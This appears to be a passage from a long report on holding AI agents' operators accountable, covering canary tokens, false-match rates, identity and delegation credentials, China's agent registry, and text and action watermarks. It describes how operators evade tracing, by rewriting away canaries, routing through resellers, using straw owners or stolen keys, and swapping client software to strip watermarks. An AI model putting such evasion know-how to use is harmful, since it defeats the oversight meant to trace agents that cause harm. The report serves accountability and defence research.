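Chocron and colleagues didn't test unmarked pages of the same length, which would have helped to settle this. They acknowledge this limit, and also that their conversations were synthetic and their models small. In the cyber tests, they chose the classifier's sensitivity after seeing the results. They also didn't run unmarked pages through the rewriting programs, so those tests can't show how often rewriting itself creates false matches.

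### How many innocent sessions a search names

A false-match rate as low as 1.5 per cent can still produce many wrong matches, because a search covers many sessions and only one of them caused the event. If there are 20,000 sessions in the window, about 300 unrelated sessions will match. Even if the right session also matches, any given match has only about a 1 in 300 chance of being correct.

The authority can reduce this number by planting again with a fresh draw and keeping only the sessions that match both times. If the two results are independent, the false-match rates multiply: 0.015 × 0.015 × 20,000 = 4.5 innocent sessions. Recovery falls too, because the search must now find the right session twice: 0.964 × 0.964 is about 93 per cent. The same calculation for all three settings gives:

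| Setting | Innocent sessions after one planting | After two | After three | Recovery after three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 300 | 4.5 | 0.07 | 90% |
| Cyber agents | 720 | 26 | 0.9 | 90% |
| Web pages | 2,120 | 225 | 24 | 91% |

About one match in six is correct after two plantings in a conversation, and more than nine in ten are correct after three. When the plantings are on web pages, about 24 unrelated sessions remain on the list even after three.

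These figures apply only if the operator isn't trying to evade detection. If the operator uses targeted rewriting, the chance of finding the right conversation twice is 0.192 × 0.192, or less than 4 per cent, while the list may still include about 4.5 innocent sessions on average. A provider that suspended every account on such a list would usually punish only innocent customers.

#### When repeated matches aren't independent

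Some innocent sessions match because of their subject matter, and they will tend to match again. Suppose 200 of the 300 false matches come from agents whose ordinary work always involves the kind of content the authority planted, and the other 100 match by chance. A second planting removes nearly all of the 100 but none of the 200. Drawing different properties for each planting helps, unless the classifier is responding to something else, such as length.

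If the agent starts a new session between plantings, the provider has to compare accounts instead of sessions, which makes false matches more likely for large customers. An innocent account with 100 sessions in the window has a 78 per cent chance of at least one false match per planting, and about a 61 per cent chance of matching on both of two plantings. The provider would need to correct for the size of each account, or the list of matches would consist mostly of its biggest customers.

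A program that removed the canaries the first time will probably do so again, so the chance of two successful matches, though still poor, could be closer to 19 per cent than to 4.

#### What a match can justify

Chocron and colleagues don't intend the protocol to trigger automatic penalties. The provider is supposed to rank the matches and have staff review them.

A single semantic match could justify preserving a session's records before the provider deletes them, since that does the customer little harm, but it can't justify suspending the account. After two matches, a reviewer could compare the few remaining logs with the authority's own copy of what the agent read. Names, amounts and the order of topics may survive a paraphrase, so a close correspondence would be much better evidence than another match from the same classifier. If the agent were doing serious damage, the provider might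 pause four or five accounts for an hour while it checked, but it should not close them until it had the result.

An exact match on a random code is far stronger evidence, but it proves only that the code reached the session. An operator who recognises the code as a canary can frame an innocent company by sending it to that company's agent, whose provider will then log it. A reviewer should be able to detect this from the rest of the session, because the code would have arrived in a stranger's message and the agent wouldn't have requested any of the harmful actions. The reviewer should check for both signs before naming anyone.

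### Tracing scrapers without the provider's help

Website owners can use planted text to investigate a system without access to anyone's logs if the system answers questions from the public. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) investigated which scrapers, the programs that copy web pages, supply content to which AI chatbots. They built 20 websites about fictitious people and companies. Each site had ten blanks for details such as a name or home town and filled them with different values for each visitor. They treated visitors as distinct if their User-Agent strings or networks differed.

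After two months, Seiden and colleagues asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated details that a site had shown to only one visitor, that visitor had probably supplied the chatbot's information. The researchers could match answers from 18 of the chatbots to a scraper.

They ignored any match that rested on a single detail, for the same reason that the canary protocol needs several properties. The smallest set had 4,761 possible values, and a site had an average of 592 distinct visitors. If a chatbot made up one of those values, it would have about a 12 per cent chance of matching some visitor. A second made-up value would have only about a 1 in 4,761 chance of matching the same visitor.

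Some results confirmed what companies already disclose, such as OpenAI's use of OAI-SearchBot for ChatGPT. Others exposed sources that no User-Agent string would have revealed. Six of the 18 chatbots returned details that the sites had shown to visitors posing as ordinary browsers, and Moonshot AI's Kimi seemed to rotate through many browser User-Agent strings. Ten returned details shown to the search crawlers of Google, Microsoft or Brave. The companies hadn't publicly documented some of these connections, including Perplexity's use of content collected by Google.

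This method needs no cooperation from a provider, and a company can't defeat it just by changing its scraper's label. But it identifies a company's system, not the account or person using it. It also wouldn't work on most operators' private agents, because outsiders can't ask those agents what they have read.

The study also points to a source of false matches for the canary protocol. Seiden and colleagues later took ten of the sites offline and told all crawlers to stay away from the other ten. Twelve of the 18 chatbots continued to return content from both groups, presumably from stored copies. A canary on a public page could reach customers in the same way, even if their agents never visited the page. An authority can limit this by showing the canary only to the suspected agent and keeping the time window short.

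### What the protocol depends on

The authority needs a way to get text to the agent. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. If the agent chooses its own targets, the authority has to predict where it will go next and place canaries there, with an alert that records when the agent reads them. Chocron and colleagues distinguish agents that return to the same place, agents that follow a predictable sequence, such as a company's staff list, and agents that only favour a certain type of target. The researchers haven't fully tested planting canaries for agents whose next move is uncertain.

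A canary can't be planted after the agent has stopped. But according to an earlier version of the paper, any passage the agent read can serve as a lexical canary if it is long enough to be unique. A supplier whose pages include a different order number for each visitor could therefore ask the provider to search for that number afterwards, provided that the operator hadn't removed it and the provider still had the text.

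Every relevant provider also has to take part, because the authority usually doesn't know which model the agent uses. It may have to ask all of them, including companies that host open-weight models for others. If five providers each had 20,000 sessions in the window, a 1.5 per cent false-match rate would produce about 1,500 false matches, and at most one of the five would have the right session. Finding no match wouldn't clear anyone, because the agent might use a provider that refused to search or kept no text, or a model on the operator's own hardware.

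Finally, the provider has to search honestly and keep the request secret from the operator. A provider might be reluctant to name a valuable customer, and the authority can't see the logs to check. The authority could test the provider by running a few agents from its own accounts, planting canaries for them, and seeing whether the provider reports those agents. That would catch a provider that searched carelessly, but not one that protected a particular customer.

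### Who may ask for a search

A system that finds whoever read a certain text could be a powerful surveillance tool. A government could plant a phrase in a dissident newsletter and ask providers which customers' agents had summarised it. Chocron and colleagues propose that providers accept only authenticated requests with a legitimate basis, limit how many each authority can make, and record them for audit. These controls are sensible, but someone still has to decide what counts as a legitimate basis.

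The closest legal parallel in the United States is a search of phone locations, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which arose from the robbery of a credit union in Virginia. Police obtained a "geofence" warrant requiring Google to provide anonymised data on every phone within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. They then requested more data on a shorter list of phones, and finally the names behind three of them. Macdonald (2026), in *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*, explains that such warrants reverse the usual order of most investigations, because the police start with a place and a time and look for a suspect.

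The U.S. Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining this location data was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. It didn't ban geofence warrants outright. A canary search also starts with everyone in a window of time, but the decision concerned location data, and courts may treat model logs differently.

Searching for a semantic canary also intrudes more on customers than searching for a lexical one. When the canary is lexical, such as a random code, a computer scans everyone's sessions but reports only those containing text that the authority planted. A semantic search may return hundreds of innocent customers' sessions, and staff may have to read some of them. An authority should therefore have to show that a lexical canary has failed, or would probably fail, before it can request a semantic search.

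The request to OpenAI suggests that the government expects to need a warrant for such records. The government sought that warrant under the Stored Communications Act, a US law on access to stored electronic communications. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) reads this as a concession that the law covers AI companies, but acknowledges that standard wording in an affidavit may be weak evidence. The center also classes the OpenAI request as a reverse warrant, because the government was trying to find out who the user was. In contrast, the FBI already knew whose account it wanted when it obtained a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI.

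A platform's abuse team can't get a warrant, although Chocron and colleagues would let such a team request searches. It may not need the operator's name, since the provider can stop the agent without revealing whose it is. Identifying the customer could then require a court order. The provider could also report how many sessions matched before anyone looked at them, much as Google first gave the police anonymised data. If 300 sessions matched, the authority would have to plant again before it could ask for a name.

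## From an account or key to a responsible person

A request signature leads to a public key, and a provider's log leads to an account, but a victim can't sue a key or an account. To find the legal person behind either one, an investigator depends on someone having checked that person's identity earlier. If that check was poor, better signatures and fuller logs won't make up for it.

### What providers know about their customers

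An account often begins with an email address, which almost anyone can get under any name. If the customer pays by card, an investigator can take the card details to the bank that issued it, which normally has to verify its customers' identities. This fails if the card is stolen or is a prepaid card bought with cash. A card also identifies only the person who paid, who in a large company may never have seen the agent.

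A provider can check identity directly by asking for a passport or similar document, often with a live picture of the customer's face. In April 2025, OpenAI announced such a check for organisations that wanted access to some of its most advanced models. One person's document could verify only one organisation every 90 days, so a banned customer couldn't immediately use the same document to return under a new company name.

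If the customer is a business, the provider can compare its details with an official register. This shows that the company exists, and a more careful check shows that the person opening the account is authorized to act for it. Neither check shows which employee ran the agent, and many registers don't reveal who really controls a company.

### Identifiers for individual agents

A well-identified customer may still run hundreds of agents. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a separate ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. The ID combines a unique identifier with information such as the system's documentation, earlier incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it.

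In one example from Chan and colleagues, a user has an agent make scam phone calls. The agent starts several sub-agents, possibly at different AI companies, and the telephone company records each sub-agent's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police follow the links from these IDs back to the original agent and ask the company hosting it to identify the user. The researchers say the police could probably do the same tracing through IP addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

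A hostile operator can break these links by copying text from one session into a new one by hand, which leaves no record that the two are related. An operator who runs the model alone can leave the ID out, unless the telephone company refuses calls without one.

A signature can show who issued an agent's ID and that nobody has changed it, but an attacker may still attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Preventing this requires securely linking the ID to each message the agent sends. Chan and colleagues warn that relying heavily on IDs without this protection could lead to false accusations against people who lack the expertise to show what went wrong. They advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive.

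*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes putting the owner's identifier on every request. The identifier would point to a document recording the legal identity of a person or organisation, and servers would refuse any request without it. It could even be a national identity number where the law allows. The proposal is one person's submission to the IETF, not a standard, and was due to expire on 27 November 2026. It would make tracing easy if the records were accurate, but it could also show every website whose agent was visiting.

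### One delegation, step by step

An agent identifier doesn't show that anyone authorised the agent to act. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose recording the authorisation in a delegation credential, which a person signs to give a particular agent limited authority. Their design extends OpenID Connect, which many "Sign in with Google" buttons use.

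Suppose Maria buys packaging for a bakery and wants an agent to collect quotes:

1. **Maria signs in.** Her identity provider, which might be Google or her employer, issues a signed ID token containing information about her.
2. **She registers the agent.** An agent-ID token gives the agent a unique identifier and can describe its abilities and limits.
3. **She signs a delegation token.** This refers to the other two tokens, for example by including their hashes, so nobody can attach it to a different person or agent. It allows the agent to request quotes from packaging suppliers but not to place orders, and it expires on Friday at 18:00. It can also give an address where suppliers can check whether Maria has withdrawn it.
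4. **The agent presents the tokens to a supplier.**
5. **The supplier checks them.** It tests the signatures, makes sure that the three tokens belong together, and confirms that the authority is still valid and covers the request. If the agent tries to place an order, the supplier refuses.

The supplier learns that the identity provider vouches for Maria's account, that someone using her signing key authorised this agent, and what the agent may do. A Web Bot Auth key may not lead to a person at all. The record can also protect Maria, because if the supplier accepts an order that exceeds the agent's limits, she can point to the limit it ignored. South and colleagues connect this to the legal doctrine of apparent authority, under which people can be responsible for someone who reasonably appears to act for them. A supplier has less need to rely on appearances if it can check what the agent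 is authorised to do.

In this design, the agent's owner controls its keys, and the supplier doesn't learn which model chose the action or whether the client software is unmodified. "Maria" may be an invented name, since South and colleagues allow the identity behind the credential to be as simple as an email account. The supplier should make the agent prove that it holds a private key, or anyone who copied the tokens could use them until Friday. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a related proposal, recommends key-based authentication for agents and advises against shared secrets.

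Delegation becomes harder to check when one agent passes work to another. If Maria's agent asks a translation agent to write to Polish suppliers, the suppliers need to see that Maria authorised the first agent and that the first agent authorised the second. Under the OIDC-A proposal, the recipient must validate this whole chain, and no agent can pass on more authority than it has. For example, the translation agent may not place orders for Maria if her own agent isn't allowed to.

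Little of this is in general use. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no widely deployed token format carries a delegation chain that a recipient can verify cryptographically. OAuth, the authorisation system beneath OpenID Connect, is designed for a person approving one application's access to one service. Developers who use it unchanged for agents often have the agent reuse the person's token, so nobody can tell from the service's log whether Maria or her agent acted. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in a November update that it was too early to know whether agent identity systems would be effective or practical at scale.

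### China's split-knowledge design

Maria's credential can reveal her to every supplier she contacts, and her identity provider may be able to track which services her agent uses. The Chinese system that He and colleagues describe hides the owner's identity from the services but lets legal authorities discover it. It does this by splitting the link between agent and owner across two government bodies.

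The owner first proves their identity through the police ministry's online service, partly by a facial check. The ministry sends a reference number, but no name, to the State Information Center (SIC), an institution under China's economic planning agency. Other organisations would get different numbers for the same person, so organisations can't use the numbers to match their records. The owner then installs the SIC's connector program and registers the agent's public key. The SIC issues a credential showing that the key belongs to an agent with a verified owner.

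When the agent calls a service that requires accountability, it uses this credential to produce a fresh proof, which the service checks and keeps. The proof gives the service a public identifier for the agent and confirms that a verified person or company is behind it. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority takes the identifier to the SIC and orders it to hand over the reference number, then orders the ministry to provide the name that matches the number.

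| Party | Knows which agent | Holds the reference number | Knows the owner's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service that the agent calls | Yes | No | No |
| State Information Center | Yes | Yes | No |
| Police ministry's identity service | No | Yes | Yes |
| Legal authority, after both orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The SIC's database lists agents and the ministry's lists names, so a thief, or a corrupt employee at either body, would need both to match an agent to a name. If a single database held everything, one break-in would let a thief match them.

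The state faces no such obstacle. He et al. acknowledge that both bodies belong to the state and that no technical control stops it from compelling both improperly. Each body can log its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to check a whole trace, because that would require both halves of the link.

Cryptography could provide a stronger safeguard by splitting the ability to reveal a name among, say, five key holders and requiring at least three to cooperate. He and his colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but object that it would be hard to manage nationally and that the state would probably appoint the key holders anyway.

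The design also has gaps as a tracing tool. Registration is voluntary. Sub-agents that use the same connector can share one key, so a trace may not show which of them acted. If an agent causes harm outside the calls that carry a proof or signature, investigators have only conventional evidence.

#### What is in use

He and colleagues reported that the system was working in internal tests and was scheduled to launch publicly in the third quarter of 2026, but they gave no usage figures. They work for organisations that helped build or run the system, and the lead author's company owns shares in the venture that operates it. They disclosed these interests and were frank about the weaknesses, but outsiders can't test their description.

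Several other Chinese schemes have gone further in public. In June, Cao (2026) reported on a new national framework in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. The first batch of codes under the framework's standards covered more than 2,000 agents (Wang and Xia, 2026, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*). A separate identity network began trial operation in Xiamen on 18 September, after an earlier trial in Beijing (Xiamen Daily, 2026, *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行*). In October, Alibaba Cloud and China's internet registry launched a third system, which uses domain names, certificates and a tamper-evident registration log (IT168, 2026, *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台*).

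None of the reports on the codes, the Xiamen centre or the Alibaba platform describes splitting knowledge between two agencies. The 2,000 codes are therefore evidence that China is registering agents, but not that the split-knowledge design works in practice.

### Stolen keys, straw owners and shell companies

If a thief uses an agent's stolen private key, even a correct trace leads to the victim. He and colleagues say their system prevents anyone from framing an innocent owner, but they mean only that an attacker can't forge the registration. Their analysis excludes theft of the owner's keys or device. Short-lived delegation tokens limit the damage. If Maria's token lasts an hour, a thief who copies it can use it for at most an hour, but a thief who also controls her sign-in account and signing key can issue more.

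A straw owner passes the identity check with their real identity and then lets someone else use the result. This is cheap if each person needs only one check, as in the Chinese design. If an operator pays someone $200 to pass it and then registers 1,000 agents in that person's name, each agent costs 20 cents. If each agent required a new check at the same price, the total would be $200,000. Other real-name systems have produced a black market in verified identities, so He and colleagues expect one here too.

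The SIC could make this harder by limiting how many agents one person can register, because it sees all of a person's agents under the same reference number. A large business would need an exception, which would give hostile operators a reason to set up a company.

A shell company can pass a business check because it legally exists. Its listed director may be another stand-in, and the investigator then has to follow bank payments or find out who paid to set the company up. Having to set up a company slows down someone who needs a new identity for every batch of spam, but it would hardly hinder a state intelligence service, which can prepare companies years in advance.

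A straw may still be a useful witness if they know who recruited them. But if the recruiter was an anonymous online contact, the investigator may have spent weeks getting a verified name without getting any closer to the operator.

### Why resold access breaks the link

A reseller buys access to a model and sells it to its own customers. Many resellers are legitimate and know who their customers are. Others use fake or stolen accounts to sell to people the provider has banned, people in countries it doesn't serve, or people who want a lower price.

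In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities by training their own models on its output. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, an average of about 670 per account, which a busy coding agent could make in a few days. According to The Hacker News (2026), MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, and commercial resellers spread the traffic across large networks of accounts. When Anthropic released new models, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to them within 24 hours, so closing accounts one at a time was unlikely to stop the company.

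Attackers are now using the same kind of access to break into computer systems. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. It said attackers were combining hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Only the resellers involve a provider account that investigators could find, and that account belongs to someone other than the attacker. Because the agency grouped open models and resellers together, its statement doesn't show how many attacks went through resellers.

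Suppose an attacker makes 400 model calls through a reseller with 20,000 accounts, and the reseller assigns each call to an account at random. The calls will be spread across about 396 accounts, mixed with other customers' work. An investigator plants a canary, and the provider finds it in one of these accounts. The match is correct because the attacker's call went through that account, but the attacker never had an account with the provider. The name on the matched account may be invented, or it may belong to a theft victim or someone who lent their name.

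A stricter identity check when the account was opened would establish more firmly who opened it, but it wouldn't identify the other person who sent the call. An investigator who overlooked this could become more confident about the wrong person.

The provider may still learn a lot about the attack. Since a call usually includes the conversation so far, even one of the 400 could show much of what the attacker had done. The provider could also search for the same conversation in other accounts to uncover the reseller's network. Anthropic identified the laboratories in a similar way, by finding patterns across many accounts. AI News lists infrastructure indicators among the clues. But a laboratory that makes millions of calls leaves far more evidence than an attacker who makes 400.

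To identify that attacker, investigators would probably need the reseller's records, such as its customers' logins, IP addresses and payments. An illegal reseller may not keep such records, or may operate where no court will order it to hand them over. Suspending the matched account would remove one of the attacker's 20,000 routes. It would also interrupt service for other customers, some of whom may have thought they were buying legitimate access.

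The provider can ask a legitimate reseller to attach a code to each call that identifies the reseller's customer without revealing the name. The reseller can then look up the customer if a court orders it to. Chan and colleagues make a similar point about agent IDs, which can be traced to the final user only if the business in between cooperates. An illegal reseller has a strong incentive to omit or invent such codes.

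### Privacy, exclusion and surveillance

Requiring users to identify themselves makes honest users give up their anonymity, and hostile operators can often get around it by buying or stealing an identity. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that less anonymity could endanger people, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to express new ideas. A worker who uses an agent to prepare evidence against an employer may not trust a promise that only the authorities can learn the worker's identity.

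Hiding a person's name doesn't prevent tracking. In the Chinese design, an agent has the same public identifier everywhere, so services can combine their records of it. If it books one household's medical and school appointments, those records may identify the family without help from either government body. The SIC can also link all of one person's agents. Chan and colleagues fear that companies would use such histories to rank people and unfairly deny some service, much as automated filters for abusive language have misclassified African American English.

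Facial recognition makes more mistakes with some demographic groups than others, and He and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who fails the ministry's check can't get a credential. The system can also block a person's agents without revealing who the person is. Only authorised agencies may request this, but He and colleagues say it isn't settled which agencies qualify or how someone could appeal.

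#### Pseudonyms that a court can open

One way to protect the privacy of an agent's owner is to let them use a pseudonym, with their name disclosed only through legal process. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the names, much as internet companies hold their subscribers' details. A shop could then deal with an accountable agent without learning who owned it, and a data breach at the shop wouldn't expose the owner's name.

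This protects people well against companies but much less against a government that controls both the intermediary and the courts. He and colleagues say such a system should be deployed only where courts credibly constrain the authorities. They decline to judge whether China's courts do, which leaves the most important question about their system unanswered. They recommend independent oversight, regular reviews of who may order a trace, and published statistics on how often traces happen. The system doesn't currently notify the person it identifies, and telling them once an investigation is over would make abuse easier to challenge.

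This privacy also hurts victims. If an anonymous agent cheats someone, that person can't find out whom to sue without persuading an authority to reveal who is behind the pseudonym. The authority may give a $50 loss low priority, even if the same agent has cheated thousands of people.

#### Checks that depend on what the agent can do

Identity checks can also be limited to agents that could do serious harm. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring IDs for large financial transactions and for services that let agents contact people. Other services could accept agents without an ID but restrict how much they do. A supplier might allow five enquiries a day without an ID and 500 with one. That would stop a badly configured agent from flooding the supplier's enquiry form, while still letting people ask for a price without giving their name.

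Providers could also match their identity checks to what a model can do, asking only for an email address for a weak model and a verified identity for one that can find serious flaws in software. Most customers wouldn't need the stricter check. But it would become less useful as open-weight models caught up, because operators could run those without a provider. A check by a bank or telephone company would stay useful for longer, since those operators would still need someone to move money or connect calls.

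## Watermarks and behavioural fingerprints in model output

Canaries mark what an agent reads, and a provider can also mark what its model writes by planting a statistical pattern, or watermark, in the choice of words. The pattern is part of the text, so someone who receives a suspicious email could in principle have it tested without knowing which client software or account it came from. Models also differ in ways that nobody planted, such as how long they pause before clicking, and researchers have used these differences to tell one model from another.

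### How a token watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. A token watermark changes how that draw works.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a simple version:

1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding tokens to start a random number generator.
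2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a favoured list and the rest. The split changes as the preceding tokens change.
3. The software raises the score of every favoured token before making the draw. When several tokens would do, a favoured one becomes more likely. When only one makes sense, that one usually still wins.
4. To test a text later, a detector with the key recreates each split and counts the favoured tokens. It doesn't need the model.

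Text from a person, or from a model without this key, should contain about as many favoured tokens as chance predicts. The detector measures the excess:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text, g is the number of those tokens on the favoured list, and γ is the share of the vocabulary on that list. So γT is the count expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that count.

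Suppose γ is 0.5 and a 200-token email contains 130 favoured tokens. An unmarked email of that length would contain 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so z ≈ 4.2. A detector with a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts, so this result is strong evidence of a watermark.

An instruction to a tool might be 15 tokens long, with 10 of them favoured. The favoured share is slightly higher than in the email, but z is only about 1.3. An unmarked instruction of that length would contain 10 or more favoured tokens about 15 per cent of the time. The normal curve that people usually use to interpret z would put this at 10 per cent. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that z-scores produce more false positives than expected. Even if all 15 tokens were favoured, z would reach only 3.9. At the email's favoured share of 65 per cent,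 a text needs about 178 tokens, or roughly 130 English words, for z to reach 4.

### Why actions carry less of a mark than essays

The model chooses only a small part of a tool instruction. If an agent is submitting a quote enquiry, the operator has already chosen the names of the tool and its fields, and the supplier's address has only one correct spelling. Suppose 12 of the 15 tokens are fixed in this way, and 6 of those happen to be favoured. If the watermark leads the model to choose favoured tokens in two of the three free positions, the total is 8 out of 15 and z is about 0.3.

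Collecting more instructions adds less evidence when they repeat the same text, because the same token after the same context always falls on the same list. An agent that sends one instruction 20 times provides no more independent evidence than an agent that sends it once.

Code has a similar problem because it often has to be exact. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that code generally carries less of the mark than other writing, although comments leave more room for it. Factual prose can be just as restrictive. For example, only "Mathematica" fits after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". *BiMark* (2025) links missed detections to low entropy, which means the model had little choice about what to write. Low entropy does not make false alarms more likely.

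The supplier can usually see only the web request, not the instruction that produced it. It does receive any prose the model wrote, such as the text of the enquiry. Watermarks are therefore better suited to tracing spam or email scams than break-ins.

### SynthID-Text in Gemini and Claude

Raising the scores of favoured tokens can make a model's writing worse. To avoid this, Google DeepMind developed SynthID-Text, which picks each token through a tournament (Dathathri, See and colleagues, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, 2024).

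The software uses the key and the last four tokens to give every candidate token a value of 0 or 1. It then draws two candidates using the model's own probabilities and keeps the one with the higher value, choosing at random if they tie. Suppose the model is equally happy with "grey" and "overcast":

| Value of "grey" | Value of "overcast" | Chance that "grey" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
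| 1 | 0 | 75% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |

The four rows are equally likely, so "grey" still wins half the time on average. But the winner's value averages 0.625, compared with 0.5 for an unmarked word. A detector with the key can find this excess by averaging over many words. If the model had given "grey" a probability of 90 per cent, the winner's average would be only 0.545, and at 100 per cent there would be no excess.

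The real system repeats the contest in layers, with new values in each. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 layers, although later layers add less because earlier ones have already narrowed the choice. When the same four-token context comes up again in a response, the software skips the watermark so that it doesn't keep favouring the same word.

Google tested the watermark on live users of its Gemini chatbot. Across about 20 million marked and unmarked responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01 and 0.02 per cent, and neither difference was statistically significant. Google then put the watermark into regular use in Gemini.

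Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude would use a version of the same method. Its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 marked models and covers text from the API, Claude Code and the cloud companies that resell Claude. The provider's machines apply the mark as the model writes, so an operator can't remove it just by changing the client software's labels. Text from six older models may not reliably carry the mark if a customer changes certain sampling settings.

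A supplier that receives a suspicious enquiry can't test it for Claude's watermark without access to Anthropic's detector, which is in private preview for regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some other organisations. A positive result would mean that Claude was probably involved at some point, but Claude might only have translated a message that a person wrote. The watermark contains no information about the user, their organisation or the chat. A negative result wouldn't rule out Claude's involvement, especially if the text was short or heavily edited.

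The detector also has to work on the kind of text an agent writes. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that a trained detector for SynthID-Text became much less accurate on text unlike its training examples. A detector trained on chatbot answers might therefore do badly on order forms and bug reports.

#### Checking for the mark without the key

Outsiders without the key struggle to establish even that a model is watermarked. Desyatirikov (2026) in *Watermark Claims Under Test* asked Claude Fable 5.1 thousands of times to write a sentence containing a long number and then choose one of four fruits. Because the watermark depends on the preceding tokens, a given number should push the model towards the same fruit however the sentence begins.

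Ten earlier versions of this test had found no effect. The redesigned one found a large effect, but 44 per cent of requests produced refusals, and some numbers produced more refusals than others. This broke a condition that Desyatirikov had set in advance, so the result counted as inconclusive. When Anthropic later listed Sonnet 5 as marked, a similar effect appeared in that model without any refusals. The measured shift rose from 0.12 to 0.47, with a pattern close to Fable's.

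The change in Sonnet 5 is good but not conclusive evidence that the watermark caused the effect. Haiku 4.5 showed no clear effect after Anthropic listed it as marked, and an open-weight model with no watermark produced a shift as large as Fable's. A receiving party would do much better to get access to the provider's detector than to attempt a test like this.

### Watermarks that encode an account

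*MirrorMark* (2026) calls SynthID-Text a zero-bit watermark, which can show that a text is marked but carries no further message. A provider could instead use a watermark that identifies the customer.

One way to trace a text to an account is to give each account its own key and have the detector try them all. With a million accounts and a threshold of 4, about 30 innocent accounts would match any given text. To reduce the chance of even one false match to about 1 in 100, the provider would need a threshold of about 5.6. If 65 per cent of tokens were favoured, the detector would then need about 350 tokens of text, nearly twice as many as at a threshold of 4.

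MirrorMark belongs to a second group, multi-bit watermarks, which encode a number in the text. Twenty bits are enough to number a million accounts. In a simple scheme, each bit determines which half of the vocabulary the model favours for one-twentieth of the tokens, so a 200-token email has ten tokens per bit. If 65 per cent of the tokens come from the favoured half, the detector reads each bit correctly about 83 per cent of the time, but reads all 20 correctly only about 2 per cent of the time. With 2,000 tokens, it reads all 20 correctly about 98 per cent of the time. Error-correcting codes can improve on this, but a short message still can't hold much information.

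*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) likewise states that detection in general requires a text to contain a long enough, mostly unchanged passage from the marked model.

An account mark would close much of the observability gap for long written messages. The provider could read the account number from a copy of the enquiry supplied by the supplier. If the provider still has its logs, it can more simply search them for the enquiry's text. The mark would be most useful when the provider has deleted its records or the customer has zero retention.

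A watermark that encodes an account number would also make ordinary customers easier to monitor. Anyone with the key could link a person's anonymous posts to one account, even years later. If the account was stolen or belonged to a reseller, the number would still lead to the wrong person.

### Marking an agent's choices

Some researchers have tried to watermark an agent's choice of actions instead of its words. *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that outsiders may see only what the agent does, not the tokens behind it.

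In *Agent Guide* (2025), the model gives a probability to each behaviour on a list. The agent's software then uses a key to make some behaviours more likely before it picks one. The detector looks for an excess of favoured behaviours, as a token detector does with words. But an agent makes far fewer choices than an essay has tokens. If half the options are favoured and the agent picks a favoured one in 26 of 40 actions, z is only 1.9. The comparison with chance is also less reliable, because an unmarked agent doesn't choose at random. A shopping agent, for example, will nearly always search before it opens a product page, and the detector has to allow for that.

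Pushing an agent towards second-best actions could also make it worse at its job, as mistakes build up over a long task. *AgentMark* (2026) therefore leaves the model's action probabilities unchanged and uses the key only to make the random draw. Suppose the model gives 50 per cent to searching, 30 per cent to opening a page and 20 per cent to going back. Instead of choosing with an ordinary random number, marked software uses a number computed from the key, which looks random to anyone without the key.

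In a simplified version of AgentMark, a detector that knows the key and the model's probabilities for each action can work out which action a marked agent should have taken. If three actions had probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an unmarked agent would match by chance 38 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²), and ten matches in a row would happen by chance only about once in 16,000 tries. But if the model had been 95 per cent sure of one of two actions at each step, ten matches in a row would happen by chance 37 per cent of the time and prove almost nothing. The full version of AgentMark also encodes an identifier of several bits in the agent's choices.

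A website doesn't normally have access to the model's other candidate actions or their probabilities. The operator does, and a provider that logged the calls might too. This kind of mark is therefore easier to check by auditing the agent's records than from outside.

A hostile operator can more easily avoid these marks by replacing the software that runs the agent, since that software picks the marked action in both designs. The marks suit a company that wants to recognise its own agents or prove that someone has copied one. A provider could apply a similar mark on its own machines when the model selects a tool, but the client software could still carry out a different action or add others.

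Research on marking an agent's actions is still young. *Is This Your Agent?* (2026) lists newer designs that mark an agent's sequence of actions or its stored memories. An agent's circumstances change constantly on the live web, and the paper says it is still an open question how reliably anyone can recover such marks under changing circumstances.

### Can an operator remove a token watermark?

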